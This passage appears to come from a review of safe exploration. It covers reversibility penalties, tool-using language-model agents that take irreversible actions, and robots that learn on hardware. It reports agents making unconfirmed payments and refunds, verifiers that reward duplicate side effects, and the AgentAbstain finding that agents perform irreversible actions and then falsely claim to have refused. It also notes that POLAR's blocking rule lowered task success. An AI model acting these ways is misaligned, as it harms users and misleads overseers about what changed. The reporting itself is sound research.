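The reversibility score of an action a in state s is then the average of ψ(s′, s) over the states s′ that the action may lead to. A push to the wall scores 0 because the box never gets back to the middle. A push from one middle square to another scores about 0.5 if the agent pushes the box equally often in each direction.

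The score can make a reversible action look irreversible if the agent rarely undoes it. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that the score is at least half the probability that the agent, under its current policy, returns to s. A score of 0.05 therefore means the agent returns at most 10% of the time, but a more skilful agent might always return. If the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ and could undo the push in K steps, the proof guarantees only that the score is at least ρᴷ/2. Undoing a push between middle squares takes nine moves, including the walk back. For an agent that picks among four directions at random, the guaranteed minimum is about two in a million, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

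One version of the method uses the score to subtract a penalty from the reward for actions that look irreversible. The other uses it to reject such actions and make the policy choose again. In a simulated field where the agent turned grass brown by walking on it, the version that rejects actions spoiled no grass while learning to reach a goal, though it learned more slowly. It had first been trained on recordings of an agent walking at random, which had already spoiled some grass.

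The same version let a random policy balance a pole on a cart for 50,000 steps, the longest the test allowed. It had learned from recordings of random attempts that lasted about 20 steps on average. Two standard learning methods balanced the pole for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

The hardest test was *Sokoban*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Only about 1% of its actions are irreversible, and some pushes take 17 moves to undo. With the penalty, a standard agent got stuck less often and solved nearly all of 1,000 levels.

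### Practising the way back

*Leave no Trace* trains a second policy to undo what the first one does. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return everything to the start. Before each action, the agent checks

Q_reset(s,a) > Q_min

If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, Q_reset is the estimated probability that the reset policy will succeed after action a. When this estimate is too low, the agent skips the action and the reset policy takes over. In the box room, an agent with a trained reset policy could push the box between the middle squares, but this check would block any push to the wall.

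An untrained network's estimates are unreliable, so the method uses an ensemble. Suppose five networks give a push to the wall a 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60% chance of a successful reset, and the limit, Q_min, is 40%. An optimistic agent goes ahead because at least one estimate is above the limit. An agent that uses the average, 34%, stops, and so does a pessimistic agent, which needs every estimate to be above the limit. In a small grid world, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, but in simulated robot tasks the choice of agent made little difference.

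In a task where a simulated arm pushed a puck, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. With a simulated runner on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training, and its final reward was higher because the runner spent less time stranded after falls. Raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 in the grid world cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

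The agent still can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. For example, it has to push the box to a wall at least once, though a good network might then generalise to the other three walls. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether someone has to pick up a puck or sweep up a broken wine glass. *Leave no Trace* did not test the method on a real robot and names that as the next step.

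Later work has built on both kinds of learned estimate. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when an agent that learns without resets is already in an irreversible state and needs a person. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep a running estimate Φ(s,a) of how often the agent gets back to a state within K steps:

Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

Here y is 1 if the agent returned in time and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the estimate changes. The agent receives a penalty of λ(1 − Φ). If an action still turns out much worse than expected, the program puts the agent back in its previous state.

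This reduced falls off the cliff by more than 99.8% in a small grid world. But Sorstkins and colleagues found that the rollback was critical, and a robot cannot roll back a fall off a real cliff. The estimate Φ could run on a robot, but it has the same weakness as the order of events. It counts a push as irreversible if the agent could undo it but never does.

An agent can recognise an irreversible action before anyone takes it only if it has an accurate model or experience with something similar. Relative reachability and AUP can use a model. The two learned methods need examples of the mistake, which could come from a simulator or from recordings of other robots' accidents.

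### Deleting, paying and sending

Language models that use software tools can also do things they can't undo, such as deleting files, paying for orders or sending emails. One advantage they have over robots is that a tool's maker can state in advance what the tool does.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) builds a simulated office in which every tool is labeled by its effect as pure calculation, reading, writing or destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because people may read it before it can be undone. A program replays the agent's actions and checks that the user confirmed every destructive one, that the agent read the current data before changing it, and that it didn't create duplicates by repeating an action.

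Before training, a four-billion-parameter model solved 53% of 498 office tasks and took 94 destructive actions without confirmation. After training on correct examples, it solved 99% and took none. The trained model then attempted 547 tasks in a simulated online shop with tools it had never seen. It succeeded on 83% of them, compared with 74% for the untrained model, but made 24 unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds, compared with 7 for the untrained model.

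The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before destructive actions in general. Adding the declared effects to the tool descriptions and varying the tool names during training reduced the number only to 19. Another training method lowered it to 5, but the model then solved only 67% of the shop tasks.

Training by reward has a further problem if the reward checks only the requested change. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct solutions to simulated office tasks and added changes nobody had asked for. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The checker accepted a run that sent one of them the request twice. The checkers for six of 48 AppWorld tasks accepted a duplicate of this kind.

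Three published training methods use tasks that include the dinner, and all three would give the duplicate full reward, so training wouldn't teach the agent to avoid it. Counting the new requests or other records fixed all six tasks without rejecting any correct solution. WorkArena's form checker accepted all 36 runs that filled in an extra field when it ran once after submission. Abrich wrote these changes by hand after reading the checkers' code, so the numbers don't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

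*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused, so an agent's own account cannot replace checking what changed.

A tool's undo function may not restore everything. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, permission to write it back, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. The paper sorts 536 tools into five classes and puts 115 in the class that is hardest to undo. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched and 67 came out higher, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change.

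The tests also show that returning to the starting state can itself do damage. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, restoring the agent's saved copy erases the colleague's work. A method that measures success by closeness to the starting state, as *Leave no Trace* does, would score this as a perfect reset.

### Does caution prevent discovery?

Irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful, and some tasks require them. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push. The usual response is to penalise irreversible actions rather than ban them, so that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The Sokoban agent learned to make irreversible pushes when it had to. But as with the delivery robot that is only penalised for collisions, a large reward can also outweigh the penalty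 for real harm.

Reversible actions can also cause harm. A refund returns the money but not the time someone spent without it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore consider reversibility together with the severity of the harm and whether the agent has permission. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead penalises an action by its rate of harm compared with a reference action. It doesn't penalise harmless changes, but designers still have to choose the reference. The baseline problem also remains in newer work on side effects, such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which still uses stepwise inaction as its baseline.

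A strict limit can suppress the behaviour the agent is supposed to find, which is a more serious objection for exploration. With λ above 1, Turner's agents never finished their tasks by reaching the goal. Reaching it ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty of λ exceeded the reward of 1. AUP can also discourage useful discoveries, because it penalises gains in ability. If a robot found a way to open a locked cupboard, it would be penalised for each of the many new goals it could then achieve.

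Avoiding irreversible actions can also make agents worse at tasks that use software tools. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks any call that changes data unless hand-written rules give a way to undo it with a score of at least 0.80. Cancelling a booking with a loss rated at 0.25 would score at most 0.75, so the agent couldn't do it. In tests with six models and three kinds of customer service, average task reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations. It rose for four of the six models on airline tasks, but fell from 0.46 to 0.21 for one of the stronger models on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues note that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the agents may have been safer even where their reward fell.

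As with the Mars rover, though, caution can also help exploration by keeping the agent from getting stuck. The Sokoban agent learned faster with the penalty. Neither relative reachability nor AUP with random goals depends on what people usually do, so both penalize a strange action no more than a familiar one with the same consequences. Learning reversibility from the order of events does depend on human habits if the recordings come from people. An action that people could undo but never undo in the recordings would look irreversible, and the agent would avoid it.

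Designers can also change the actions themselves. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better planner can't make an action easier to undo once it has been taken, but better tools can, for example by including a way to reverse each step. In the box room, adding a handle would let the agent pull the box as well as push it. The agent could then get the box out of any corner, so it could try all 240 arrangements even under a strict ban on irreversible actions.

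## Physical robots that learn without human demonstrations

Most of the tests of irreversibility took place in simulation, where the program could restore anything the agent broke. On a physical robot, even a harmless attempt takes several seconds and wears the gears a little. Even so, robots have learned useful behaviour by trial and error, without copying anyone. Some search entirely on hardware, while others search in a simulator and use the hardware only to choose among the results.

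### Choosing a new gait after an injury

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it lost a leg, even if no one had planned for that injury. The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers describe each gait. Each number can take 21 values, which allows more than 10⁴⁷ gaits.

The team first ran MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity algorithm described earlier, on a simulated robot with all its legs. The algorithm grouped gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest gait in each group. After 40 million simulated tests, which took two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. Running the same tests on the real robot, at eight seconds each, would have taken ten years.

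The map's predictions are wrong for an injured robot, so the robot corrects them in a loop:

1. It picks the gait with the highest value of predicted speed plus 0.05 times the uncertainty of that prediction.
2. It walks that way for five seconds and estimates its speed with a depth camera.
3. It corrects the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
4. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

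This is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a statistical model to decide which expensive test to run next. The model here is a Gaussian process that learns the gap between simulation and reality. If we ignore measurement noise, the prediction for a gait x after one test of another gait x₁ is

prediction(x) = simulated(x) + k · [measured(x₁) − simulated(x₁)]

where k is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more similar the two gaits are.

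Suppose the map predicts 0.40 metres per second for a gait that relies on the missing leg, but the robot reaches only 0.05, a gap of −0.35. For a similar gait with k = 0.5 and a simulated speed of 0.38, the prediction falls by half that gap, to about 0.2. The prediction for a very different gait that hardly uses the missing leg stays at 0.30, so the robot tries that gait next. If it reaches 0.28 and no other prediction is above 0.30, the search ends.

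When one leg was shortened, unpowered or missing, or when two legs were missing, the robot typically found a working gait in 8 trials and 66 seconds. The new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait on the damaged robot. On the undamaged robot, the method found gaits about 30% faster than the standard one. Only 2 of 240 searches reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule.

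The map accounted for most of the robot's speed. In a simulated comparison with 17 trials per search, the robot reached 0.26 metres per second with the full method, 0.21 with gaits picked at random from the map, and 0.04 with Bayesian optimisation but no map. The robot can therefore adapt quickly only if the search in simulation has already found a suitable gait. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of damage. It reached its target every time with 12 of them, but only 60% and 80% of the time with the other two, because the movements it needed were outside the map.

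### Walking without feet

The same kind of search produced the elbow-walking gait described earlier. People chose the six measurements that define the map, so the map is a human prior, but it led the search to a gait people didn't expect. The map included a cell for gaits with no foot contact, so the algorithm kept searching for one. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second of each attempt, so the robot's feet could touch the ground before it flipped onto its back without that contact being counted.

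The real robot might never have discovered how to walk on its elbows. It carries its camera on its back, so flipping over would have landed it on the camera. After a flip, the camera software tended to report impossible distances, which the team counted as zero. Even if the robot had walked well on its elbows, it would probably have received the same score as if it had fallen over.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for simple, physical two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. A well-known hand-designed solution steers with small corrections to the left and right. Some evolved robots backed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in loops. Despite looking inefficient, spinning worked at high motor speeds where the hand-designed solution reacted too slowly, and it was less affected by differences between individual robots.

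Searching on hardware can also produce results that work only on that hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two signals apart. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature. It performed worse when Thompson switched off parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. The circuit relied on real physical quirks of that chip rather than a simulator bug, but it was still of little use on another chip.

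### Building a collection on the robot itself

A robot that builds its own map of gaits has to deal with resets, because every gait leaves it somewhere new. Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, use the variety of gaits to solve this. If the robot gets close to a wall, it can try a gait that should move it away.

An ensemble of neural networks learns from the robot's own movements to predict what each new action will do. The algorithm runs a quality-diversity search inside this learned model and keeps the candidates that look new or better than those already in its collection. A selection rule discards candidates that would take the robot somewhere unsafe and ranks the rest, for example by novelty. The robot then carries out the top-ranked candidate, and the algorithm adds the result to both the collection and the model's training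 data.

The rule measures safety by

ε(s) = (distance from s to danger − β) / (largest such distance so far − β)

where β is a safety margin. The value is 1 at the safest place the robot has visited and 0 at the edge of the margin. The simplest version of the rule accepts any behaviour that should leave ε above 0. A stricter one requires

cos θ ≥ ε(s) · (1 − ε(s))

where θ is the angle between the predicted movement and the direction in which safety increases fastest. The robot may turn up to 90 degrees away from that direction when ε is 0 or 1, and about 75 degrees when ε is 0.5. Lim and colleagues describe the rule as strictest near the edge, but the formula is strictest halfway.

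If the robot leaves the safe area anyway, it stops exploring and uses the tested behaviour that should bring it furthest back towards safety.

In simulation, a six-legged robot tried 10,000 behaviours in a circular area. With this method it never needed a reset, while ordinary quality-diversity search needed an average of 54 and a version with the learned model but no selection rule needed 114. The method also found slightly more types of behaviour than the version without the selection rule, and both found more than ordinary search. The limit doesn't permanently rule out any type of gait, because walking left can be unsafe in one place and safe in another. But it restricts only where the robot goes, so a gait that grinds the gears would count as safe if it stayed inside the circle.

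In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023), Smith, Lim and colleagues moved the method to a 3D-printed four-legged robot. It explored within half a metre of the centre and had another quarter of a metre to recover. If it went further, training stopped. The robot trained for two hours without human help or a simulator, although a motion capture system tracked its position.

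The robot tried about 600 behaviours per run, which capped the size of its collection. The collection was varied enough for the robot to find its way through a maze. Without the recovery policy, the robot tried only about 100 behaviours before it left the area, and in the maze it got stuck in corners and hit obstacles. Across all the experiments, one run failed at the start because the ten random gaits that begin each run took the robot out of bounds. The team doesn't report how often the robot fell, but they had limited how far the legs could move, partly to keep it from turning over.

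The search measured variety by where the robot ended up after five seconds. Two different gaits that reached the same place counted as the same type, so the search did little to favor strange gaits.

The team also tried a version with the recovery policy but without the learned model. It built a collection about as good as the full method's, but needed about 1,400 tests instead of 600. At five seconds each, the 1,400 tests filled almost the whole two hours. The full method's tests took only 50 minutes, but computation used most of the remaining time, so the model reduced wear on the robot without shortening the run.

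This trial also tests a form of curiosity on hardware, because the full method preferred novel behaviours. That preference came as part of the model, so at most it reduced the number of tests. The radio-controlled car that learned to drift with SOMBRL is better evidence that an exploration bonus helps on a real machine, because without the bonus the car usually failed to learn at all.

### Learning to walk from scratch

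In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained an A1 robot dog without simulated experience or demonstrations. The robot moved randomly for a minute, then updated its policy after every action, twenty times a second. It learned to walk in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces: foam tiles, a soft mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. On the tiles, it succeeded in all four runs.

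At first the robot mostly shuffled backwards. After ten minutes it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance, and after fifteen it walked more cautiously. In the mulch, it learned to kick up its front feet to dig through. An attempt ended when the robot tilted more than 30 degrees, and a separate policy from earlier work then put it back on its feet. People lifted and turned it when it reached the edge of the area. The team doesn't report how many times it fell.

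In early tests, the reward measured forward speed from the robot's point of view. The robot learned to move "forward" quickly by diving onto its head. In a simulator, this badly specified reward would have had no physical consequences, but here a real robot hit its head. The team fixed the problem by rewarding only movement along the ground.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) started the same type of robot on its back. It learned a model of how its body moves and practised inside that model while it kept moving in the real world. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. Its gait was a *pronk*, in which all four legs push off together. When the team then pushed it with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

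This was a single run, and people moved the robot whenever it ran out of space. The team marked the robot's falls on a graph but gave no total. The reward also specified much of the solution. The robot received reward first for being upright, then for holding its hips, shoulders and knees near the angles of a standing pose, and only then for moving forward, so a robot walking on its elbows would have received nothing for its speed.

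In one of the team's experiments, an arm moved a soft object between two bins. The bins weren't slanted, so the team tied the object to the gripper with a string to make it less likely to get stuck in a corner. After learning from rewards for grasping and placing, the arm sometimes used the string to pull the object out of a corner before picking it up, which nobody had demonstrated.

### Another robot as a safety harness

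Humanoid robots fall more easily than four-legged ones, so they usually hang from a fixed frame while they learn. The frame limits what they can try and often drags them off balance. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the frame with a robot arm that holds a small humanoid by four elastic ropes. The arm yields when the humanoid moves sideways or forwards, gradually reduces its support, and lifts the humanoid back up after a fall.

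The humanoid learned from scratch to swing back and forth while hanging from the arm, which took 15 minutes. The arm measured the force of the swing, and the reward depended on that force without specifying how to move the legs. The arm sometimes helped the swing and sometimes resisted it. For walking, the team started with a policy trained in simulation and adjusted only a short list of numbers that describe the robot's physics. This doubled its walking speed in 20 minutes but left it little room to discover a new way of walking.

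Hu and colleagues write that learning from scratch on real humanoids remains rare. Many legged robots don't learn on hardware at all. For example, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained a robot dog entirely in simulation (*Isaac Sim-to-Real*, 2026). Without further training, the real robot followed speed commands about as well as it did with its built-in controller and recovered better from large disturbances.

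### How far from an engineer's design?

| Robot | Time on hardware | What it learned | What people had fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged six-legged robot | About a minute | Gaits that work with missing or broken legs | Repeating joint movements and the map's six measurements |
| 3D-printed four-legged robot | 2 hours | Walking to many different places | Repeating joint movements, limited joint range, variety measured by final position |
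| A1 in *A Walk in the Park* | 20 minutes per surface | Walking on five surfaces | Small movements around a standing pose, a target speed |
| A1 in *DayDreamer* | 1 hour | Rolling over, standing and pronking | Joint angles for standing, a target speed |
| Small humanoid | 15 minutes | Swinging | A target size for the swing |

An engineer would recognise nearly all of these behaviours as sensible ways to walk, but might not have thought of the exact limp that suits a robot with two missing legs, or of digging through mulch by kicking. The strangest gait, walking on the elbows, came from a simulator. The strangest behaviour on hardware came from small wheeled robots that could spin without falling over.

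This is partly because the designers had ruled out most alternatives. In *A Walk in the Park*, one joint in each leg could move only about 11 degrees either way from its resting position, and the other two about 23 degrees. Together with the 30-degree limit on tilting, these restrictions prevented the robot from discovering how to walk upside down.

The choice of measurements that define a map seems to matter less for performance. When Cully and colleagues picked six measurements at random from a list of 63, the simulated damaged robot walked only about 4% slower. But the choice determines which kinds of variety the search preserves. For example, a map based only on where a robot ends up would have had no cell for walking without using its feet.

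### Wear and time

The A1 had few attempts available, so it needed joint limits to keep its search to a small range of movements. The limits also look like a safety measure, and a change to the resting pose did reduce failures on the real robot. But in simulation, where falling does no damage, the robot still made no progress without the limits. A shortage of time can therefore keep a robot as close to familiar behaviour as a strict safety limit would.

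Robots can collect experience much faster in simulation than in the real world. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine mention earlier work in which many simulated copies of a robot collected 80 hours of experience in 20 minutes. Their own physical robot collected about 17 minutes of experience in the same time.

Unlike the dangers in earlier sections, wear builds up through attempts that are individually safe. When the damaged arm tried random movements without a map, it often hit itself. Cully and colleagues note that one collision was unlikely to break it, but hundreds could wear out its gearboxes, so they checked each movement in a simulator first. A safe set that certifies actions one at a time would not account for this cumulative damage.

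Wear also limits what researchers can learn from physical robots. Cully and colleagues ran at least 360,000 gait tests in simulation to compare their method for the six-legged robot with five alternatives. They used simulation because the tests would have taken months on the real robot and would have repeatedly broken it or worn it out. The hardware evidence for these methods therefore comes from far fewer runs than the simulated evidence.

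A robot's surroundings can change during long training. The robot arm in *DayDreamer* learned its task at night, in a room with large windows. When the sun came up, its performance collapsed, and it needed about five hours to recover.

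## Physical robots that start from human demonstrations

A robot learning to walk gets some reward as soon as it moves forward a little, but a robot arm pushing a memory card into a computer gets none until the card is in its slot, and random movements almost never put it there. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested three tasks of this kind on real arms: inserting a memory card, fitting a panel to a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan. Arms trained without demonstrations or human corrections had a 0% success rate on all three. Most robots that learn to handle objects in the real world therefore start from human demonstrations.

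### Why start from a pretrained model?

The usual starting point is now a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into the next second or so of movement. Its training can include tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations in which people steered robots by remote control, so it tends to attempt roughly the right movement. If it succeeds even one time in five, reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

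Robots trained only by imitation usually aren't reliable enough to work alone. According to the 2026 Stanford lecture *RL for Robot Foundation Models*, their success rate often levels off at around 80%, while a robot working alone often needs to succeed at least 99% of the time. Demonstrations are also weakest where precision matters most, because people steering a robot tend to be slow and inconsistent in the last millimetre of a movement.

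Reinforcement learning can fix this, but retraining the whole model is awkward because it has billions of parameters and no estimate of how good an action is. According to the lecture, PPO works on these models but needs so many attempts that its results are limited to simulation. On real robots, engineers either leave the large model unchanged and train a small network beside it, or collect a batch of attempts and then retrain the model. The lecture says there is no satisfying solution yet.

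### A person who takes over

Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, trains a small network instead of using a vision-language-action model, and starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of one task. A person watches the robot practise and takes control with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. This operator resembles the mentor in the earlier proofs, but decides when to step in instead of waiting for a request from the robot. A second network, trained on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, determines whether each attempt earns a reward.

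The tasks included assembling parts of a computer and an IKEA shelf, fitting a timing belt over two pulleys, and knocking one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. By the end of training, the operator no longer had to intervene. The robots then succeeded in every test, while robots that only imitated similar amounts of human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. The trained robots took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the robots that only imitated.

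The team also tested methods that tie the robot more closely to its demonstrations. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Method | How it uses people | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPG | 200 demonstrations, with a pull towards them | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| Residual RL | Adjusts a policy that imitates 200 demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| IBRL | Mixes an imitating policy with a learned one | 75 | 0 | 95 |
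| HIL-SERL without corrections | 200 demonstrations as extra training data | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| HIL-SERL | 20 to 30 demonstrations, plus corrections in the first two tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Luo and colleagues argue that the other methods did worse because they depend too heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. The table only partly supports this. Without corrections, HIL-SERL averaged 49%, better than DAPG and Residual RL but worse than IBRL's 57%. The corrections accounted for most of the difference, so the robot that did best also got the most help during practice.

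HIL-SERL learned some behaviour by itself. If the robot held a USB plug badly, it let go and picked it up again before inserting it, which the team attributes to exploration during training. But the team also mapped where the arm went while learning to insert the memory card, and found that its path narrowed into a funnel around the demonstrations and corrections. The robot became very reliable in that funnel without moving far from what people had shown it.

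### Editing the model's proposal

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, combine this kind of practice with a large pretrained model in *RL Token* (2026). They first train the model on one to ten hours of demonstrations of the task and then freeze it. During practice, the robot repeats four steps:

1. The frozen model looks at the scene and proposes the next second of movement.
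2. An added network compresses the model's internal description of the scene into one short list of numbers, the "RL token".
3. A small network receives the token, the robot's own position and the first ten proposed actions. It outputs an edited version of those ten actions, with a little random noise.
4. The robot carries them out, which takes a fifth of a second.

After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. The team uses this method only for the hardest part of each task, such as when a plug meets its socket. The frozen model does the rest. During training, a person decides when to switch between the two.

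The small network learns by minimising

−Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

Here ã is the model's proposed action, a is the edited action and x is the observation given to the network. Q estimates the later reward, so the first term favours actions that lead to success. The second term penalises the edited action for differing from the proposal, and β sets the strength of that penalty. If a person takes over, their action replaces ã in the training data, so the penalty trains the robot to act more like the person's correction.

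Suppose that Q rises by g for each unit of distance the robot moves away from the proposal in the best direction. Moving a distance d changes the loss by

−g·d + β·d²

The slope of this expression is −g + 2βd, which is zero at d = g/(2β). Moving further adds more to the penalty than to the expected reward. If Q rises by 0.1 per millimetre, the best deviation is 1 millimetre when β is 0.05 and 5 millimetres when β is 0.01.

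Deviations also have a limit that doesn't depend on the slope. A success earns 1 point and a failure 0, so if Q is accurate, no edit can raise it by more than 1. A deviation is therefore worthwhile only if βd² is at most 1, so d can't exceed 1/√β, or about 4.5 millimetres when β is 0.05. The robot won't choose a much better movement that starts 20 millimetres away, even if that movement always succeeds and Q is accurate.

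The limit applies to only a fifth of a second at a time, though. The model then makes a new proposal from wherever the robot has ended up. The hardest part of a task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 25 to 100 such edits, so small deviations can add up to a path that no demonstrator took. Because the penalty is squared, ten deviations of 1 millimetre together incur only a tenth of the penalty for a single deviation of 10 millimetres.

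### What the robot discovered

The team tested the method on four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each task involved 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. The success rate for inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot became up to three times faster in the hardest part of the tasks. Half of the robot's Ethernet insertions were faster than every demonstration by an expert operator.

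The best evidence that the robot found something new is a change in how it inserted the Ethernet plug. Speed alone doesn't show this, because a robot could just repeat a demonstrator's movements in half the time. The original model often approached the socket, backed away, adjusted its aim and tried again, sometimes several times. After practice, the robot usually pushed the plug straight in. If that failed, it kept pressing and used the give in the parts to work the plug into place, with a slight wiggle that wasn't in the demonstrations.

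The wiggle is a real discovery, but it is close to what people had shown. The robot was already holding the right plug against the right socket, and each part of the wiggle was a small change to the demonstrated motion. A penalty on distance from the demonstrations allows this kind of discovery, provided that the estimated reward rises with each change.

When the team removed the penalty by setting β to zero in the Ethernet task, performance fell more than after any other change they tested. The network had to choose 140 numbers (ten actions of 14 numbers each), and without the penalty it had only an unreliable Q to guide its search. DSRL, by contrast, could only choose among movements the model already made, because it picks the random noise from which the model generates its actions. As a result, it was much slower than RL Token, though it succeeded about as often.

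### When the better behaviour is rare

Another common penalty applies to probabilities instead of distances. The *KL divergence* measures how differently two policies distribute their choices. If a robot maximises its reward minus β times the KL divergence from its prior policy, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

(prior probability) × e^(A/β)

where A is the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it does than the prior policy's average. An action with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

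If a behaviour has a prior probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1, and everything else has an advantage of about 0, then with β = 0.1 the formula multiplies the behaviour's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That brings the odds to about 0.02, so the robot would choose the behaviour about 2% of the time. Halving the penalty to β = 0.05 raises the factor to e²⁰ and the odds to about 485 to 1, so the robot would choose it almost every time.

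However, the robot can apply this formula only after it has learned that the advantage is 1. If it explores by sampling from its prior, it tries the behaviour once in a million attempts on average, whatever the value of β. At one attempt a minute, a million attempts take almost two years. In practice, the robot may never discover a behaviour that the penalty would allow, because it makes too few attempts.

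RL Token can sometimes avoid this wait for a lucky sample, because it follows the slope of Q. If wiggling a little helps a little, the robot can gradually learn to wiggle more. The slope doesn't help with the tower of blocks described earlier, where no series of small changes leads to the better method.

### Learning from labelled attempts

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) use a technique related to the KL penalty to retrain a whole vision-language-action model. Their method, RECAP, trains a second network to predict how long the robot still needs to finish the task. An action that leaves the robot closer to finishing than expected is labeled "Advantage: positive", and other actions are labeled "Advantage: negative". The model learns from both kinds, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is later put to work, the model always receives the positive label, so it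 produces actions like those labeled positive in training.

By Bayes' rule, asking for a positive label changes the probability of an action a as follows:

P(a | positive) = P(a) · P(positive | a) / P(positive)

If 40% of all actions get the positive label, no action can become more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely in one round. Even if these gains multiplied from round to round, a one-in-a-million behaviour would need about fifteen rounds to become common, and the team's experiments on folding T-shirts and assembling boxes ran for two rounds. Each round also restarts training from the pretrained model to stop the policy from drifting.

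RECAP works well for improving what the robot can already do. In the hardest laundry task and in making espresso, it more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. In another test, shirts started in a position from which the original policy often folded them wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

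People supply much of the novelty. When an operator takes over, RECAP labels all of the operator's actions as positive, even if the second network rates them poorly. Amin and colleagues say takeovers help the robot get past problems it can't solve by exploring, but note that operators don't always choose the best action. Otherwise, the robot explores only through the randomness of its own policy, which they call relatively naive. If a behaviour had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each attempt, the robot would have a 0.06% chance of trying it in 600 attempts.

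### Practising where nobody has demonstrated

In *TwinRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of how much the demonstrations matter. They divided a table into regions A and B and gave a robot 30 demonstrations of inserting a block, all in region A. The robot used Octo, a small vision-language-action model. After imitation training, the robot never succeeded in region B.

The team then let the robot practise in region B by itself. After 40,000 steps, or about two hours, it still didn't earn rewards consistently. Although it could already insert a block elsewhere on the same table, its attempts in region B succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from.

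Human help only partly solved the problem. With an operator correcting it, the robot passed 90% success in region A after about 45 minutes. In region B, it learned much more slowly and less steadily, and didn't reach a comparable level in the same amount of practice. The operator's corrections led to successes there, but the team thinks they were too small a part of the robot's data to outweigh what it had learned from region A.

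Adding examples from region B before practice did help. The team filmed the scene with a smartphone, built a *digital twin* (a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings), and used it to generate 30 artificial demonstrations in region B. A robot trained on these and the original 30 succeeded there 62.5% of the time before any practice. The next table shows a similar test with a hexagonal block, again before practice. Every robot in that test also had 30 real demonstrations from the covered region.

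| Artificial demonstrations, covered region | Artificial demonstrations, uncovered region | Success, covered region | Success, uncovered region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 30 | 30 | 70% | 30% |
| 60 | 30 | 80% | 40% |
| 30 | 60 | 70% | 70% |

The full method also lets the robot practise in the twin, and uses the twin to find starting positions where the robot tends to fail, so that the operator can help with those. After about 20 minutes of real practice per task, the robots averaged 95% success across four tasks and both regions. *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with laboratory equipment, with an average success rate of 98% on five tasks after at most 25 minutes of real practice each.

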